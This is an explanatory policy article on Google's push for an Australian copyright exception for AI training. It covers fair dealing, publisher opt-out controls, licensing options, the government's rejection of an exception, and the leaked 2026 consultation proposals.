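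## Why did Google ask for a copyright exception, and what became of the request?

Google asked for an exception because Australian law gives companies no clear right to copy works for AI training, and it argued that this drives investment overseas. The Australian government ruled out an exception in October 2025 and turned to paid licensing. But in 2026 it also considered letting developers train on Australian works unless the owners opted out, according to consultation documents tabled in the Senate that September. The government had not released draft legislation by early November.

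### Why AI training raises a copyright question

To train a language model, a developer collects, stores and repeatedly processes a huge number of texts. This involves copying them, which copyright reserves for the owner, so the developer needs either the owner's permission or an exception in the law.

Australia's best-known exceptions come under fair dealing, a closed list of purposes that includes research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. A use for any other purpose can't qualify, however reasonable it is. US fair use has no closed list, and courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. AI developers can therefore argue that training is fair, and some have succeeded. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), a US judge held that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent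 library from pirated copies was not.

A text and data mining (TDM) exception would add computer analysis to the uses that Australian law permits. Its effect would depend on how it was drafted. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research, while the EU also allows commercial mining unless the copyright owner opts out.

Copyright law is territorial, so Australian law mainly governs copying that happens in Australia. US law covers the copying a company does to train a model in the United States, even if the company later sells the model to Australians. An Australian exception would therefore matter most to companies that want to train models in Australia.

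### How copyright came into a safety consultation

The proposed data guardrail would have required organisations to obtain their training data legally and disclose its sources. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s proposed Guardrails for High-Risk AI and Copyright Law*, a post on a copyright blog, welcomed the disclosure rule because copyright owners need to know which works developers have used before they can license them or enforce their rights. But it raised the question of which country's law would decide whether data was legally obtained, such as whether Australia would accept data that a company had scraped in the United States in reliance on fair use there.

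With a strict answer and no exception, a developer might have needed a licence for every protected work in its training data. According to the blog post, no workable system existed for licensing content on that scale. A safety rule could then have barred a model from high-risk uses in Australia because of how its developer had collected text overseas.

Other technology companies had similar concerns. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) warned in a copyright submission against "indiscriminate disclosure" of training data sources, datasets and collection methods, whether through the guardrails or the Copyright Act. This wording is compatible with a more limited duty, such as the EU's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content.

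### How Google's request developed

Google had asked for an exception before the government proposed the guardrails. In a submission to a review of copyright enforcement, it recommended that the government consider new fair dealing exceptions, including one for text and data mining, according to InnovationAus. It gave Google Translate as an example of a product that depended on more flexible copyright laws, because the company had trained it on large amounts of publicly available data.

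DIGI preferred a flexible exception to a series of narrow ones. It gave the example of training software to detect child sexual abuse material, which requires both illegal and harmless images. DIGI wasn't sure that the existing fair dealing exceptions covered such research. This is a good argument for exempting safety research, but it doesn't show that commercial chatbots need an exception too.

In its 2023 AI submission, quoted by Rappler, Google added "workable opt-outs" to its request. These were a concession to publishers, but Google did not explain how they would work. In its policy agenda for Australia, Google cited support from the Productivity Commission and the Australian Law Reform Commission for copyright rules that encourage innovation. Both bodies had recommended US-style fair use in the previous decade, before chatbots became popular.

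By the time of its 2024 submission, Google was using the opt-outs, now called publisher controls, to argue against disclosure. Media executives wanted the government to make developers disclose what they had used, and Capital Brief expected the disagreement to lead to a fight over payment.

### Do publisher controls make disclosure unnecessary?

A Sydney newspaper can add a robots.txt file to its website, listing the automated crawlers it wants to keep out and the pages they shouldn't visit. Compliance is voluntary, and blocking a crawler doesn't affect text it has already collected, as Gizmodo's *Google Says It Will Scrape Publishers’ Data for AI* pointed out.

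Google-Extended, introduced in September 2023, is a name that the newspaper can list in this file. Google's crawler will still visit the site, but the company promises not to use the pages to train future Gemini models or to help the Gemini app answer questions. The setting doesn't apply to Google Search, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. When Google wrote its submission, a publisher that wanted to stay out of those summaries had to limit the previews of its pages in ordinary results or leave the search index, and it could lose readers either way.

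In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority addressed this problem by proposing to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and out of the training of AI models outside search. The proposal concerned Google's market power, not copyright or Australian law, but it is evidence that the controls Google relied on in 2024 did not give publishers enough choice over the company's AI products.

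The controls have other gaps too:

- **Past training.** If Google trained a model on the investigation before the newspaper opted out, the new setting doesn't remove what the model learned.
- **Copies elsewhere.** If another site republishes the text, that site's owner decides which crawlers to block.
- **Works that are not online.** A novelist who has never put a book on the web has no page on which to opt out, but someone else may have uploaded a pirated copy.
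- **Other developers.** Google-Extended binds only Google. The newspaper has to find and block every other company's crawler separately, and hope that each one complies.

Even if opt-out controls worked perfectly, a newspaper would still need developers to disclose what data they had used. It would need that information to check that companies were respecting its opt-out, to negotiate payment for past use or to bring a claim. The guardrail also had purposes unrelated to copyright. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic tool may need to know whether the training data included patients like its own.

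Google's argument is stronger against a duty to disclose training data in great detail. A list of every page used in training would be enormous and could reveal how a company selects its data. Those are reasons to require summaries, or to show the full records only to a regulator, but not to drop disclosure altogether.

### Does investment follow copyright law?

Google argued in the enforcement review that AI investment "is happening and will continue to happen overseas" because Australia lacked flexible copyright exceptions. It named the United States, Singapore and Japan as countries with better rules, and warned that Australia might only ever import some technologies. In its later agenda, Google called permission to train on publicly available data "a strong predictor" of leadership in local AI innovation.

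The claim is plausible for model training. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed its first Australian data centre deal, to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion site in Queensland. Anthropic was expected to run its Claude models there, but not to train them unless the law changed. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the two sides had dealt with the copyright barriers.

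Those deals also show that companies will build or rent data centres in Australia under the current law. Google committed A$1 billion over five years from 2021 to Australian infrastructure, research and partnerships, including an AI research hub in Sydney. Singapore and Japan have permissive copyright rules, but neither leads AI development. The leading models come mostly from the United States and China, which have many other advantages, including money, researchers and large domestic markets.

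Some of the evidence also comes from companies that are negotiating, and a company that hopes to change the law has a reason to say that its investment depends on the change. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) covers one such offer by Anthropic, which a politician called a "dirty deal". Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, said his organisation wanted AI training to happen in Australia if developers paid for it: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

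### One news article under four sets of rules

The table shows what would happen if a developer wanted to use the newspaper's investigation to train a model in Australia.

| Rules | May the developer copy the article? | What can the newspaper do? | Would it be paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Generally not without permission | Refuse, sell a licence, or sue if it discovers the copying | If it agrees a licence or wins in court |
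| TDM exception | Yes, within the limits of the exception | Put the article behind a paywall, though this may not be enough | No |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the newspaper has opted out | Opt out before the developer copies the article | Only if it opts out and then sells a licence |
| Paid licence | Yes, on the licence's terms | Refuse or set a price if licensing is voluntary; a statutory licence would remove the right to refuse | Yes |

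The current law gives the newspaper the most control in principle, but that control is hard to use when developers don't disclose their data. An opt-out lets a publisher with technical staff keep some control, but it does much less for a freelance journalist whose work appears on a dozen sites.

Developers also reasonably object to the current law because a single article adds very little to a large model, and finding and negotiating with its owner may cost more than the article is worth. But this supports collective licensing at least as much as a free exception. Under a collective licence, the developer would deal with one organisation, which would share the money among the many owners it represents.

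In May 2025 the Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for Australian writers, artists and publishers, extended its annual licence for businesses so that employees could include news content in AI prompts (Copyright Agency, 2026). It began consulting members about licences for training language models only in March 2026, so the market that rights holders want to protect is still at an early stage.

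### The government rules out an exception

The Productivity Commission considered the idea in its draft report of August 2025. According to *Copyright and AI*, by the law firm MinterEllison, the report put forward three options: leave the policy unchanged, make licensing easier, or create a fair dealing exception that would cover text and data mining. The third was close to what Google had requested in the enforcement review.

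Musicians objected strongly. One told a Senate committee that an opt-out would pit individual artists "against global, billion-dollar companies". According to Startup Daily, creators and politicians at a hearing on the proposal also criticised the commission for consulting too little with creative industries. The commission replied that it had not taken a position on an exception, although its chair, Danielle Wood, had suggested that changing copyright law could help local AI companies compete. The Tech Council, whose members include Google, reportedly told the committee it had no one available to appear.

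Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining on 26 October 2025. The government's Copyright and AI Reference Group was due to meet the next day to discuss a collective licensing system under which developers would pay, and cheaper ways to enforce copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). In its agenda, Google had welcomed the group's creation as a way to give businesses legal certainty.

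The Copyright Agency (2025) applauded the decision on behalf of its 40,000 members. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance of creative industry groups, reported that the Productivity Commission had also become more cautious and recommended waiting three years before creating any AI copyright exemptions. In April 2026 the government confirmed that it was not considering a TDM exception, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

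### Pressure to reopen the question

By July 2026, AI companies were offering tens of billions of dollars in data centre investment in return for the right to train on Australian works. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that the proposal had split the governing Labor Party. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to reject it in a speech on 15 July. He said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He said this included control over the price of the work, and called anything less theft.

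The speech did not settle how licensing would work. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, lists three models Rowland was still considering: voluntary, collective and statutory licensing. Only a purely voluntary system clearly matches Albanese's promise, because artists under a statutory licence can't refuse to license their work or negotiate a price.

On 15 September, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age describes two options in the document. Under the first, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the second, the developer would sign deals with industry organisations, which could also grant access to works by non-members. Under both, creators who didn't want their work used for training would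 have to "digitally protect" it.

Shadow attorney-general Michaelia Cash called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". This describes the first option fairly well. Once a developer had enough deals, it could use the work of a freelance journalist who had no deal, and it is unclear whether the journalist would be paid. The second option is closer to collective licensing, but it too would let developers use work without each owner's permission unless the owner opted out.

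The opt-out resembles Google's 2023 proposal but adds a requirement to strike deals, which Google had not requested. The first option might even help Google against smaller competitors, because start-ups would find it harder to sign enough deals to qualify.

Media and creative organisations from many countries then wrote to Albanese. In their joint letter, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and others called robots.txt an "unworkable" way to opt out, and said the proposals would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. They also argued that the proposals would breach treaties that restrict copyright exceptions, including the Berne Convention. A breach is possible, but it would depend on the details of the Australian law, since the EU and Japan belong to the same convention and have exceptions that cover commercial AI training.

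The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. In November, Anthropic told the parliamentary AI inquiry that it understood the government was considering "some sort of conditional approval", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, warned that the proposals could make the country a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have been the most prominent companies in this phase of the dispute. It is unclear whether Google supports either of the leaked options.
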